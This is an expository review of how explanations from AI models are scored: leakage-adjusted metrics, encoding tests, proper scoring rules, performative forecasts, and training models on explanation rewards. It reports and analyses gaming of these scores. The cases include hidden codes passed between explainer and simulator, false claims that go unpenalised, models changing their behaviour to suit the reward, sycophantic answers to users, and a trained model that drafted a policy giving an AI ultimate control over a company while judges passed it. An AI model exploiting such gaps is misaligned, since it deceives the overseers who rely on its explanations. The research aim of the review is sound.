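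Researchers who study AI explanations have worked mainly on leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a small LLM as a simulator and had it predict each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. They counted an explanation as leaking if the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone. They then computed the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two:

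$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right).$$

The two groups count equally, however many explanations each contains, so an explainer can't get a high score just by leaking more often.

This adjustment can reverse a ranking. On common-sense questions with three options, the simulator was right 90.1% of the time with human-written explanations and 92.3% of the time with explanations from a model that wrote them after choosing an answer. But the leakage-adjusted gain was 14.7 points for the human explanations and −1.3 points for the model's.

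Hase and colleagues don't consider an explanation bad just because it leaks the answer. One model answered "exhaustion" to a question about marathon runners and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. This gives away the answer but also gives a reason for it. By their test, about 85% of the human explanations for the common-sense questions leaked, as did about 97% of those for SNLI, the task of judging how two sentences are related. The 3% that didn't leak therefore determine half of the SNLI score. Crowd workers also rated leaking explanations higher, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

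The leakage test also has problems when base rates are skewed. With explanation A, a simulator who can't see the request always predicts that the model will answer and is right 900 times, so LAS counts those 900 explanations as leaks although none of them reveals the output. The adjusted score is 0 for A and 0.011 for B. The 20 refusals that B identifies also count as leaks, because a simulator can predict them from "the model always refuses this kind of request" alone. The test can't distinguish a leaked output from a rule that determines the output.

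### Subtracting a restatement

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with an empty one. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator", which merely combines the question and the answer. If *b* is this restatement, *r* the real explanation and *y* the answer, the score is

$$\text{REV}=\log g(y\mid r,b)-\log g'(y\mid b),$$

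where *g* and *g′* are predictors trained with and without the real explanation. Averaged over a test set, this is an information gain with the restatement as the baseline.

Human explanations for one set of common-sense questions had an average REV score of 0.79. Human explanations for SNLI averaged only 0.08, because most of them follow a template such as "A implies B", and model-written explanations for SNLI scored below 0.01. On the common-sense questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human judges did, while LAS reversed the two that the judges liked least.

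The baseline restatement already contains the answer, so an ideal predictor would have a log loss of zero after reading it, and no explanation could then score above zero. For the chatbot, "the model refused this request" leaves no uncertainty for A or B to remove. REV can give positive scores only because its predictors don't always recover the answer from the restatement. An explanation that leaks the answer more explicitly may therefore earn credit for making it easier to recover.

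This does happen on yes/no questions, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found. They proposed an alternative that works in three steps:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words that influence it most. Such a model probably can't follow an argument, so it will mostly rely on leaks.
2. Have another model rewrite those words to fit each possible answer, while the true answer and the rest of the explanation stay the same.
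3. Train the final predictor on all the versions together, with a penalty if it relies on anything that works in one version but not in another.

A predictor trained this way learns to ignore "the answer is True", because the same question now also appears with "the answer is False". The RORA score is the average log probability this predictor assigns to the true answer, minus the average for a predictor given only the question. It therefore estimates V-information for predictors that ignore leaks.

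Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on StrategyQA. The human explanation for the claim that Chuck Norris could ride a horse, for example, lists facts such as "People can ride horses". The table compares these facts with three texts that leak the answer.

| Score | Human facts | Facts plus answer | Restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, no safeguards | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
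| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Without safeguards, the answer alone scores more than five times as high as the facts. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks the answer, because the non-leaking group is empty. Only RORA scores the facts about the same with and without the answer, and well above the texts that contain no facts. It also agrees better with human judgments of individual explanations, with a correlation of 0.36 versus 0.05 for REV.

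However, RORA's scores depend on the tester's settings. If the penalty is too weak, leaks still raise the score, and if it is too strong, all scores fall towards zero. RORA may also penalize good explanations that are simple. If one phrase in an explanation correctly identifies what determines the output, a small model can use that phrase too, and the second step will treat it as a leak.

REV and RORA also measure how well a text supports an answer, so a persuasive argument can score well even if the model chose the answer for another reason. In Jiang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 and three other LLMs explained answers taken from the dataset rather than answers they had chosen themselves. GPT-4's explanations still scored 0.283, more than twice as high as the human facts.

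### Codes in the choice of features

An explanation can leak the output without stating it. Suppose an explainer for the bank's model shows one item from each application as the reason for the decision. It shows the applicant's first name after an approval and the phone number after a rejection. Neither item affects the decision, but a simulator who notices the pattern can predict every output.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found such codes in real explanation methods. One of them, L2X, trains a selector that sees a whole image and picks the most important pixels, together with a predictor that sees only those pixels. On handwritten digits, the predictor reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel. No single pixel reveals that much about a digit. The selector had itself recognized the digit and signaled it to the predictor through the position of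 the pixel it chose.

Their remedy, EVAL-X, uses a predictor trained on random selections of pixels, so it can't learn the selector's code. With this predictor, accuracy on L2X's selections fell to 11.4%, close to chance for ten digits. They then trained a new selector, REAL-X, against a predictor of this kind, and its selections gave 86.7% accuracy under EVAL-X. Two radiologists who compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays also ranked REAL-X first almost every time.

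But a selector with access to the evaluating model can get past EVAL-X. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports that ten words chosen this way from film reviews gave 83.7% accuracy, high enough to escape detection.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an exact definition of such codes. Let *v* be the features an explanation shows, *a* their values, and *E*ᵥ = 1 the event that the explainer chose those features. The explanation is *encoding* if, for some explanations that actually occur,

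$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\,E_v=1)\ne P(y\mid x_v=a).$$

In other words, the choice of features reveals something about the output that their values don't.

An encoding explanation can look reasonable. Suppose the bank's model considers savings for self-employed applicants and debts for everyone else, and its decision follows the relevant item 90% of the time. Half the applicants are self-employed, half have high savings and half have low debts, independently of one another. The explainer shows only the relevant item and leaves out employment status. A reader who sees "savings are high" and takes it at face value forecasts a 70% chance of approval, because savings matter for only half the applicants. But the explainer shows savings only when they matter, so the true chance is 90%.

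EVAL-X scores the face-value forecast, which has an average log loss of 0.637 bits. An explanation that always shows only the type of employment has a loss of 1 bit, because employment alone doesn't predict the decision. EVAL-X therefore gives a better score to the explanation that hides the role of employment. Showing employment together with the relevant item would give the lowest loss, 0.469 bits, but an explainer limited to one item can't show both.

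Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y\mid x_v=a)\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\right].$$

In the bank example, the choice of item carries 0.147 bits. With α = 20, which they used, the score of the one-item explanation falls from −0.637 to −3.57 bits, well below the −1 bit that the explanation showing only employment scores. They prove that any given non-encoding explanation scores higher than any given encoding one if α is large enough. A useless non-encoding explanation can therefore outscore a fairly useful encoding one, so STRIPE-X is better at detecting hidden reasons than at measuring how much an explanation helps.

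Puli and colleagues' score detected encoding in explanations by Llama 3. They wrote short reviews that described a day with one adjective and a film with another. Each review ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. Llama 3 had to judge the film and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective applied to the film. Its explanations scored −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest score a non-encoding explanation can have on this task. Puli and colleagues leave free-prose explanations to future work.

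### Asking about a different input

Counterfactual simulation removes the simplest leak, an explanation that repeats the model's answer, without a special score. When Chen, Zhong and colleagues ask whether penguins can fly, repeating the model's answer about eagles is little help. If the simulator already knows the original output in both rounds, as in Mayne and colleagues' study, repeating it adds zero bits. Shuffling the explanations, the check that Chen used on Neuronpedia, doesn't catch this leak, because a leaked answer is useful only for its own case and the score falls after shuffling just as it would for a good explanation.

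Other leaks still help prediction when the input changes. An explainer that can guess the next question may answer it in advance, openly or in a code like L2X's. Leaked label names, as in Poché and colleagues' classes-as-concepts baseline, also help on new texts, as do facts about the task that aren't specific to the explained model.

Some tests with altered inputs reward an explanation for mentioning everything in the input. In one, the tester inserts a word into the input, and the explanation counts as unfaithful if the output changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) cites a 2024 observation that a model can pass this test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. A copy would also maximize Zhu and Rudzicz's relevance score, which measures how much information an explanation carries about the input. In counterfactual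 simulation, by contrast, a copy adds nothing if the simulator already has the original input.

An explanation can also contain false statements without being penalized. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) criticizes a method in which one model describes another's internal activity in words, and the description counts as faithful if the activity can be reconstructed from it. A false claim that doesn't affect the reconstruction is not penalized. Information gain has the same problem. If the chatbot added an invented company policy to explanation A, and the simulator's forecasts stayed the same, the score would still be 0.193 bits.

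### Telling causes from correlates

Suppose explanation A is correct, and the chatbot tends to refuse requests for the dose of a drug. Suppose also that all these requests, and no others, happen to contain the abbreviation "mg". According to a rival explanation, the chatbot tends to refuse requests containing "mg". On ordinary requests, the two explanations lead to identical forecasts, so both save 0.193 bits. They also have the same accuracy and Brier score, and lead the employee to the same decision about what to check. No scoring rule can distinguish them on these requests, because scoring rules use only the forecasts and the outputs, which are the same for both.

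To separate explanation A from its rival, the tester has to use requests for which their forecasts differ. If the tester deletes "mg" from the 200 requests but leaves the question about the dose, the chatbot still refuses 45% of them. Explanation A still leads to a forecast of 45%, while the rival leads to 1.25%. Scored with log loss as before, A now saves 0.59 bits per request over a base-rate forecast, and the rival loses 1.28 bits.

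Leakage is different because the tester can often deal with it on the original questions, by changing what the simulator knows beforehand or which cues it can use. LAS, REV and RORA all do this in some way, and any of them could use a proper score. But none of them would help with "mg", which neither restates the output nor encodes it.

A new question helps only if it breaks the correlation. Another 200 requests about doses would probably contain "mg" as well. Editing a request can change several things at once, for instance if it no longer makes sense without the abbreviation. The tester also has to think of the rival explanation before designing an edit that could expose it.

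A complete table of the chatbot's responses to every possible edit would allow perfect predictions, but it would not describe the process that produces those responses. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations of neural networks should describe causal mechanisms and make falsifiable claims. Testing a claim about a mechanism means changing the model's internal activity as well as its inputs.

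*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers added concepts to an LLM's internal activity and studied how it detected them. They identified the 200 features that most strongly promoted the answer "Yes". Several of these were linked to exclamations and expressions of surprise, and they became active when the researchers added a concept. But switching them off made no meaningful difference to how often the model detected the concept. Switching off fewer than 200 features that push against "Yes" reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. An explanation based on the first set would have named features that accompany detection and seem to favor the right answer, but that the model hardly needed.

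## What a proper score guarantees when someone is rewarded by it

When a company pays people by a score, or trains a model to raise it, the score influences the explanations and outputs it measures. A score is *incentive compatible* for a party if no other strategy gives that party a higher expected score than reporting truthfully. In a test of an explanation, the simulator reports a probability, the explainer chooses the words, and the explained model produces the output. A proper score is incentive compatible for the simulator, but in general not for the other two.

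One system can have more than one of these roles. A chatbot that explains its own answers is both the explainer and the explained model, and the LLMs that Gondil asked to predict their own refusals were both the simulator and the explained model.

The proof that the log score is strictly proper holds the true probabilities fixed and varies only the report. It therefore applies to a simulator that aims for the highest expected score and can't affect the output. People don't always aim for the highest expected score. Someone who dislikes risk may shift a forecast towards 50%, because the payment then depends less on what happens. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, mentions an old remedy, paying in lottery tickets. The tester turns the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so a Brier loss of 0.09, for example, gives a 91% chance. Anyone who wants the prize prefers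 the higher chance, whatever their attitude to risk.

The other condition is that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast can influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. A tester can usually meet this condition by keeping the simulator's forecasts away from the model being explained.

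### "Usually" or "always"

Suppose a chatbot complies with a random 70% of requests of a certain kind. An explainer that knows this can write "I usually comply" or "I always comply". A literal reader takes "usually" to mean 70% and "always" to mean 99%. Accuracy is the same for both words, because both lead this reader to predict compliance every time, which is right 70% of the time. The log score penalizes "always" by about 1.12 bits more per request on average.

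Suppose a reader who discounts what chatbots claim takes "usually" to mean 60% and "always" to mean 70%. If the true rate is 70%, "always" is false but gives this reader the correct forecast, so the log score rewards it.

| Reader | Log loss with "usually" (bits) | Log loss with "always" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| Cautious | 0.91 | 0.88 |

As with ALMANACS, the expected log loss is the entropy of the output plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the reader's forecast. The explanation can change only the divergence, so the explainer scores best with the text that leads the reader to the forecast with the smallest divergence. An honest text is the best choice if readers interpret it correctly, but a false one may score better if they don't, because the tester compares only the forecast with the outputs.

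This also limits how much a false text can gain over the honest one. No text can bring the expected loss below the entropy, and the honest text's expected loss exceeds the entropy only by the divergence that comes from misreading it. A false text can therefore gain at most this divergence, which is 0.03 bits for the cautious reader.

The choice of score can affect which text comes closest. Suppose the chatbot complies 97% of the time, and a reader takes "usually" to mean 90% and "almost always" to mean 99.9%. The Brier score favours "almost always" because 99.9% is closer to 97% in percentage points. The log score favours "usually" because it heavily penalises a forecast of 99.9% on the 3% of requests that the chatbot refuses.

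An explainer that writes one text for many readers has a stronger incentive to be honest. In a mix of literal and cautious readers, "usually" has the lower average log loss once about 3% of them are literal. Under the Brier score, which penalizes overconfidence less, the threshold is about 11%.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used varied readers for a similar reason in *Self-CTRL*. They trained a model to make its stated rules for handling requests agree with its responses. A rule such as "be safe" can mean refusing almost everything or almost nothing, so a single judge's reading could decide the score. They therefore averaged the verdicts of eight LLM jurors, whose instructions favoured or rejected four moral theories.

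Pres and colleagues, however, asked the jurors whether each response complied with the rule, not for a forecast. They had tried asking how likely each response was under the rule, but the probabilities varied too little to be useful for training. A compliance verdict is not a proper score, and a rule that forbids very little is compatible with almost any response. In one case, the trained model drafted a policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's priorities. The model's stated rule for requests about human control of AI ruled out only unrelated harms, such as instructions for hacking credit card systems. All eight jurors judged the response compliant. Under log loss, a rule that left a reader's forecast at 50% would have received a penalty of one bit.

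### Private codes

Readers can also learn how an explainer uses words. Suppose an explainer writes "always" about requests that the chatbot complies with 70% of the time, and "usually" about requests it complies with 99% of the time. A simulator trained on enough of these explanations will correctly forecast 70% for "always" and 99% for "usually". The explainer and simulator then score as well as a pair that uses the words in their ordinary senses. An outsider who reads the explanations as plain English loses 1.12 bits per request on the "always" requests and 0.45 on the "usually" requests.

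*Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* explains that, by Bayes' rule, an explanation changes an ideal reader's forecast only if the explainer is more likely to write it for some outputs than for others, whatever its dictionary meaning. Training the explainer and reader together on a forecast score therefore does nothing to keep words at their ordinary meanings. For example, the L2X selector and the predictor trained alongside it developed a code in which the position of a pixel signalled the digit.

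The same note outlines two ways to train an explainer. In one, developers train a guesser and an explainer to imitate people. They then freeze the guesser and train the explainer to raise the guesser's accuracy, with a penalty for departing from the explanations people give. In the other, they train a single model end to end to write an explanation and then answer, and reward it for the accuracy of the answer. The first method protects better against private codes, because a frozen guesser can't learn one. The explainer could still exploit phrases that the guesser already misreads, as with "always" and the cautious reader, though the penalty limits how strange those phrases can be. Testers can look for a code by giving the explanations to people or models that took no part in the training.

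### Paying for honest text

In *ElicitationGPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) tried to apply a proper score to text. They worked with courses where students review each other's homework and an instructor's review serves as the truth. They wanted to score a review's meaning rather than its exact wording. They point out that standard language model training, which applies the log score to each next word, can rate "I don't know" below a wrong answer just because the phrase is rare in the data.

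Their method has three steps:

1. An LLM summarizes the instructor's reviews of an assignment as a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
2. The LLM records whether a student's review agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't address it.
3. A proper scoring rule compares these records with the instructor's view. It treats silence as a forecast equal to the share of submissions for which the point is true.

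*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule. If a point is true of 20% of submissions, the rule gives the following scores.

| Student's review | Point is true | Point is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 0.375 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 0.625 |
| "I don't know", or silence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who hasn't read the homework has an expected score of 0.5 from any of the three, so bluffing doesn't help. A student who knows the answer scores 1 or 0.625 by stating it.

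The text score is proper as long as the LLM misreads a reviewer's position less than half the time. Even if it misreads more often, a reviewer with no information can do no better than saying "I don't know". But these guarantees don't determine whether a reviewer should write "usually" or "always", since the LLM would record both as agreement. Wu and Hartline assume that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows nothing beyond the average, which suits homework better than a chatbot that complies 70% of the time.

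A proper rule may also reward things that nobody cares about. Lu and colleagues therefore searched for the proper rule closest to the scores that instructors had given the reviews. On 516 reviews from two algorithms courses, the fitted rule correlated at 0.72 with the instructors' scores, compared with 0.29 for the better of two earlier rules. The instructors' scores are not proper and could reward guessing or padding. The fitted rule approximates them without that weakness, provided the LLM reads well enough.

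Many texts have no instructor's review to compare with. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) score a review of a scientific paper by how well it lets an LLM predict what another reviewer wrote. In a variant, they score only the improvement over what the LLM could predict from the paper's abstract. Reviews by people scored higher on average than reviews by GPT-4, which in turn scored higher than reviews by GPT-3.5. The variant penalized the machine-written reviews more heavily than the original score did, as expected if they mostly restate the abstract.

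This method offers a weaker guarantee. If the LLM predicts well enough, telling the truth is approximately a reviewer's best strategy when the other reviewers also tell the truth. But reviewers might settle on another strategy. The paper cites 2016 work by Gao and colleagues on related payment schemes for peer grading, where everyone taking the same low-effort shortcut was also an equilibrium.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, tested how easily they could inflate various scores by altering peer reviews, summaries and answers without adding information. They used alterations such as appending empty sentences, rephrasing, or making every claim more extreme. When an LLM judge rated each text against a reference text, the average score rose significantly in 18 to 26 of the 30 combinations of dataset and alteration,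 depending on the judge.

Scores based on shared information were more robust to the alterations. One of them breaks the reference into single claims, asks an LLM whether the text supports each claim, and subtracts the support for claims from an unrelated reference, so generic filler tends to cancel out. None of the alterations raised this score significantly. With Claude Haiku 4.5, they raised scores significantly in 20 tests when it acted as a judge but in none when it answered these narrower questions, so the method seems to matter more than the model. The score most like information gain is the rise in the log probability of the reference after an LLM reads the text. The alterations raised it significantly in seven tests.

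Resistance to manipulation had a price. The LLM judges agreed better with human ratings than the claim-based score did in 15 of 16 comparisons.

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on manipulation. By the data processing inequality, rewording a text can't add information about a reference that the writer hasn't seen. Rewording can therefore raise the score only through errors in estimating the information, and by at most 2ε if those errors never exceed ε. But the error has to stay small for every rewording a writer might try, including ones designed to confuse the LLM. The 30 tests used fixed alterations, and Xu and colleagues leave searches for new ones to future work.

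### Paying for improvement

Information gain and NSG both compare a forecast with an earlier one, so anyone who can make the earlier forecast worse can raise the score. Suppose a tester rewards a simulator by information gain, and the same simulator makes both forecasts. The simulator maximizes its expected reward by making the second forecast honestly. But the tester subtracts the first forecast's score, and an honest first forecast has the highest expected score, so it leads to the lowest expected reward. For the chatbot that refuses one request in ten, a simulator that honestly forecasts a 10% chance of refusal at first gains 0.193 bits per request from explanation A, while one that first forecasts a 99% chance for every request gains about 5.7 bits.

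Hanson's *market scoring rules* avoid this problem by paying people to improve on somebody else's forecast. If the previous report was *r*ₜ₋₁, a person who replaces it with *r*ₜ receives

$$S(r_t,i)-S(r_{t-1},i)$$

when output *i* occurs. This person can't change the previous report, so the second term doesn't affect which new report is best. That is the honest one, as it would be under *S* alone. Paying for improvement is therefore safe for a forecaster who has no influence on the baseline.

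A sponsor can pay a series of forecasters in this way. Suppose the first starts from the chatbot's base rate and uses explanation A to cut the log loss from 0.469 to 0.276 bits per request, and the second uses the fuller explanation, with its four refusal rates, to cut it to 0.253. They earn 0.193 and 0.023 bits, for a total of 0.216. The sponsor's expected total payment can never exceed 0.469 bits, the entropy of the starting forecast. Each payment measures only what an explanation adds to the earlier ones, so if the fuller explanation had come first, its user would have earned the whole 0.216 bits and A's user would have earned nothing.

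Hanson notes that this analysis ignores a person's influence on later reports. For example, someone could falsely raise the forecast of a refusal from 10% to 50% and expect to lose 0.53 bits. If a rival trusted that report and raised the forecast to 70%, the first person could return it to 10% and expect to gain 1.15 bits, for a net gain of 0.61 bits.

NSG has the same weakness as information gain, because it is the share of the simulator's original errors that the explanation removes. If accuracy with the explanation stays at 90%, lowering the baseline accuracy from 80% to 60% raises NSG from 50% to 75%.

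A simulator can lower the baseline by guessing carelessly in the first round, and a researcher can lower it by choosing a weak simulator. Testers can prevent the careless guessing by taking the baseline forecasts from a separate simulator that is rewarded by its own proper score. They can also name the simulators before the study begins. Neither precaution stops the model being explained from lowering the baseline by becoming harder to predict.

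### When the forecast changes the outcome

A proper score no longer gives a simulator a reason to be honest if the simulator can influence what it forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies such forecasts, which it calls *performative*. In its example, a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a bank run, and readers consider it when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If publishing *p* makes the true chance *f*(*p*), an honest forecast is a *fixed point*, where *f*(*p*) = *p*. But the forecaster's expected score is *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), so changing the report also changes the true chance used to calculate that score.

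Suppose the chance of a run is 20% when the newspaper publishes a forecast of 0%, and rises by half a percentage point for every point in the forecast. The only honest forecast is 40%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.24. Publishing 0% lowers the expected loss to 0.20, the best possible, although the true chance is then 20%. Under log loss, the penalty for a forecast of 0% is too severe for this to work, but the forecaster still does best with a dishonest forecast of about 18%, which makes the true chance about 29%. Under both scores, the forecaster gains by making the event easier to predict.

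Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score fails in some such case, even when there is only one honest forecast and the forecaster has limited influence. Under mild assumptions about how *f* varies, the best report is almost never honest. They also simulated 948 random relationships between forecasts and outcomes, each with five possible outcomes. The report with the best quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score) was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

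When several forecasts would be honest, some can still have better expected scores than others. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, with expected log losses of 0.47, 0.97 and 0.47 bits respectively. A forecaster who considered only honest reports would avoid 60%, but would have no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably fail.

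For yes-or-no events, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit, the tester can design a proper score that makes the dishonesty as small as they like. The stakes then become very uneven, so a forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near one probability and only cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the dishonesty as small as the tester likes.

A better remedy is to choose each forecast as if the outcome's probability were fixed. The newspaper could publish a forecast, observe the true chance that results, publish that figure next, and repeat. Starting from 0%, its next forecasts would be 20%, 30% and 35%, approaching the honest 40%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also showed that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that avoid it in a model with audits.

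### Changing the behaviour to suit the score

The explained model has more influence over the outcome than the newspaper does, because it produces the outcome. Training a model to score well on its explanations may therefore change its behaviour without improving the explanations.

The table compares the chatbot with two altered versions. One refuses everything, and the other refuses the half of requests that begin with a letter from A to M. Both describe their rule truthfully, and the simulator is given each version's refusal rate beforehand.

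| Behaviour | Log loss with explanation (bits) | Information gain (bits) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, explanation A | 0.276 | 0.193 | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Refuses requests beginning with A to M | 0 | 1 | 100% |

A model rewarded for low log loss can earn the reward by behaving more simply. If the reward is information gain or NSG, the model scores highest when its behaviour is hard to guess but easy to explain. A bank's model could score perfectly by rejecting half of all applicants according to the first letter of their surname and stating that rule in its explanation. The explanation would be honest and the score would be proper for the simulator, but the bank would have a worse model.

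Freezing the baseline forecasts doesn't solve this. Suppose they come from a simulator who expects the original chatbot's refusal rate of 10%. If the chatbot now refuses everything, the simulator's log loss is 3.32 bits per request, and the explanation "I refuse everything" reduces it to zero. Market scoring rules don't solve it either, because the explained model can still make the previous forecast wrong by changing its own behavior.

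Pres and colleagues found that rewarding agreement between a model's stated rules and its responses favoured simple behaviour. A model that refuses every request and says so would achieve perfect agreement. To prevent that, they added a reward for engaging with requests unless the stated rule called for a refusal, and they continued ordinary instruction-following training. Their models also often settled on vague principles such as "be safe", so they asked for specific criteria on what the model would refuse. They warn that the method may still discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words.

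They could also train only the explanations and try to keep the behaviour fixed, much as the newspaper should treat the chance of a run as fixed. In one of their tasks, a model generates flips of an imaginary coin and separately states the coin's chance of heads. The reward is the average log probability that the stated chance assigns to the model's own flips. A number needs no interpretation, so this explainer is in the same position as a simulator and gets the highest expected score by stating the honest number.

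The guarantee holds only while the flips stay the same. Even with a perfect description, encoding a coin that lands heads 70% of the time takes an average of 0.88 bits per flip, while a coin that always lands heads takes none. The same network produces the flips and the description, so training the description can also change the flips. Pres and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting from the flips the model produced before this training. The penalty discourages drift but can't rule it out, so testers also need to compare the model's behaviour before and after training.

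## Experiments that train on explanation scores

Several teams have used explanation scores as training rewards. Depending on the team, the reward is based on correct predictions, log probabilities, LLM judges' verdicts, an estimate of mutual information, or the quality of people's decisions.

### Rewarding correct predictions

Hase and Potts reward a model when its step-by-step reasoning on one question helps a simulator predict its answer to a related question. Their method, *counterfactual simulation training*, has five steps:

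1. Make pairs of related questions. In one version, the first question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the second is the same question without the cue. In the other version, an LLM writes the second question, for instance by replacing "most" with "least".
2. Run the model on both questions and record its reasoning and answers.
3. Have the simulator predict the second answer from the first question, the reasoning and the first answer. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning.
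4. Have an untrained copy of the model rewrite any reasoning that scored 0, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to six rounds. If *x* is the first question, *r*⁺ and *y*⁺ a successful piece of reasoning and its answer, and *r*⁻ and *y*⁻ a failed one, the training loss is

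$$-R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x)-0.4\,R\log\left(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)\right),$$

apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite.

The weight *R* rises to 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. A simulator that doesn't see the reasoning rarely guesses that a cue has changed an answer, so the reasoning can make this difference mainly when a cue has changed one. A high weight on those cases therefore trains the model to report a cue's influence, but also to let cues change its answers. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models, while a higher weight could increase it and a lower one could reduce it. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers to the second questions, to keep those answers stable.

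The method worked well with cues, raising the geometric mean of the true-positive and true-negative rates by 31 to 48 points on four datasets for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The widely quoted gain of 35 points comes from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. The paper's summary calls it a gain in accuracy, but it too is measured in the geometric mean. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the simulator detected only 12% of the cases where a cue changed the answer before training. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of the other cases. If cues changed one answer in five, that improvement would add about 15 points to plain accuracy.

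In one test question, a woman asked whether it was wrong to have eaten her husband's last donut, and said she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning mentioned her opinion but not that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the model first argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. It still flattered the user, but the flattery was now visible in its reasoning.

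The rewriting step produces reasoning of this form. Its instructions tell the model to argue for the answer it gives without the cue, then say that it is changing its answer because of the cue. The simulator tests whether this statement matches the model's behaviour, not whether the model went through those steps. The second question is always the first one without its cue, so the model can answer it in advance.

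On general questions written by an LLM, the model can't know what the second question will change, and simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Some of that rise came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, which also raised simulator accuracy without the reasoning on two of the four datasets. On the other two, the simulatability gain grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

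The figures of 35 and 2 points are in different units, so comparing them exaggerates the contrast. But another experiment suggests that predictability matters. Hase and Potts moved the cue to the second question, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen. It could only guess which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator.

The method also failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment in the question that marks one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the geometric mean from 34% to 72% with cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% with cues against one. The model learned the training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions with the same cues. Hase and Potts suspect this is related to language models' trouble with negation.

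The training carried over well in other directions. A smaller model trained on MMLU questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three datasets it hadn't seen. Hase and Potts also tried training without rewriting, using only reinforcement learning, where a model tries many responses and learns from their rewards. This took about five times as long, and the average reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words, while it hardly changed in length with rewriting. Training usually lowered the model's accuracy on the questions themselves by one or two points.

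In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) use a similar reward without a simulator. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and check whether the model's answer changes. The reward is 1 if the answer changes and the explanation mentions the insertion, or if neither happens, and 0 otherwise.

A model can raise this reward too by changing its behaviour, since it would earn the full reward if it ignored every insertion and mentioned none. Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between an insertion's influence and its mention in the explanation, which a model could not raise this way. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from near zero to as high as 0.66 on familiar datasets and 0.69 on an unfamiliar one. The researchers also checked whether explanations had become very short or copied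 the question, and found no sign of either. But models trained on one kind of insertion learned little or nothing about the other.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models' predictions correlated with the truth at more than 0.66, but the models still rarely mentioned the insertion when explaining their answers. A model can evidently learn to predict an influence on its answers without learning to report it, so the reward has to apply to the explanation itself.

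### Rewarding likely behaviour and judged agreement

In the coin task from Pres and colleagues, the reward is a log score. If the model's own flips contain *h* heads and *t* tails, and it states a chance of heads *p*, the stated chance earns

$$\frac{h\log p+t\log(1-p)}{h+t}.$$

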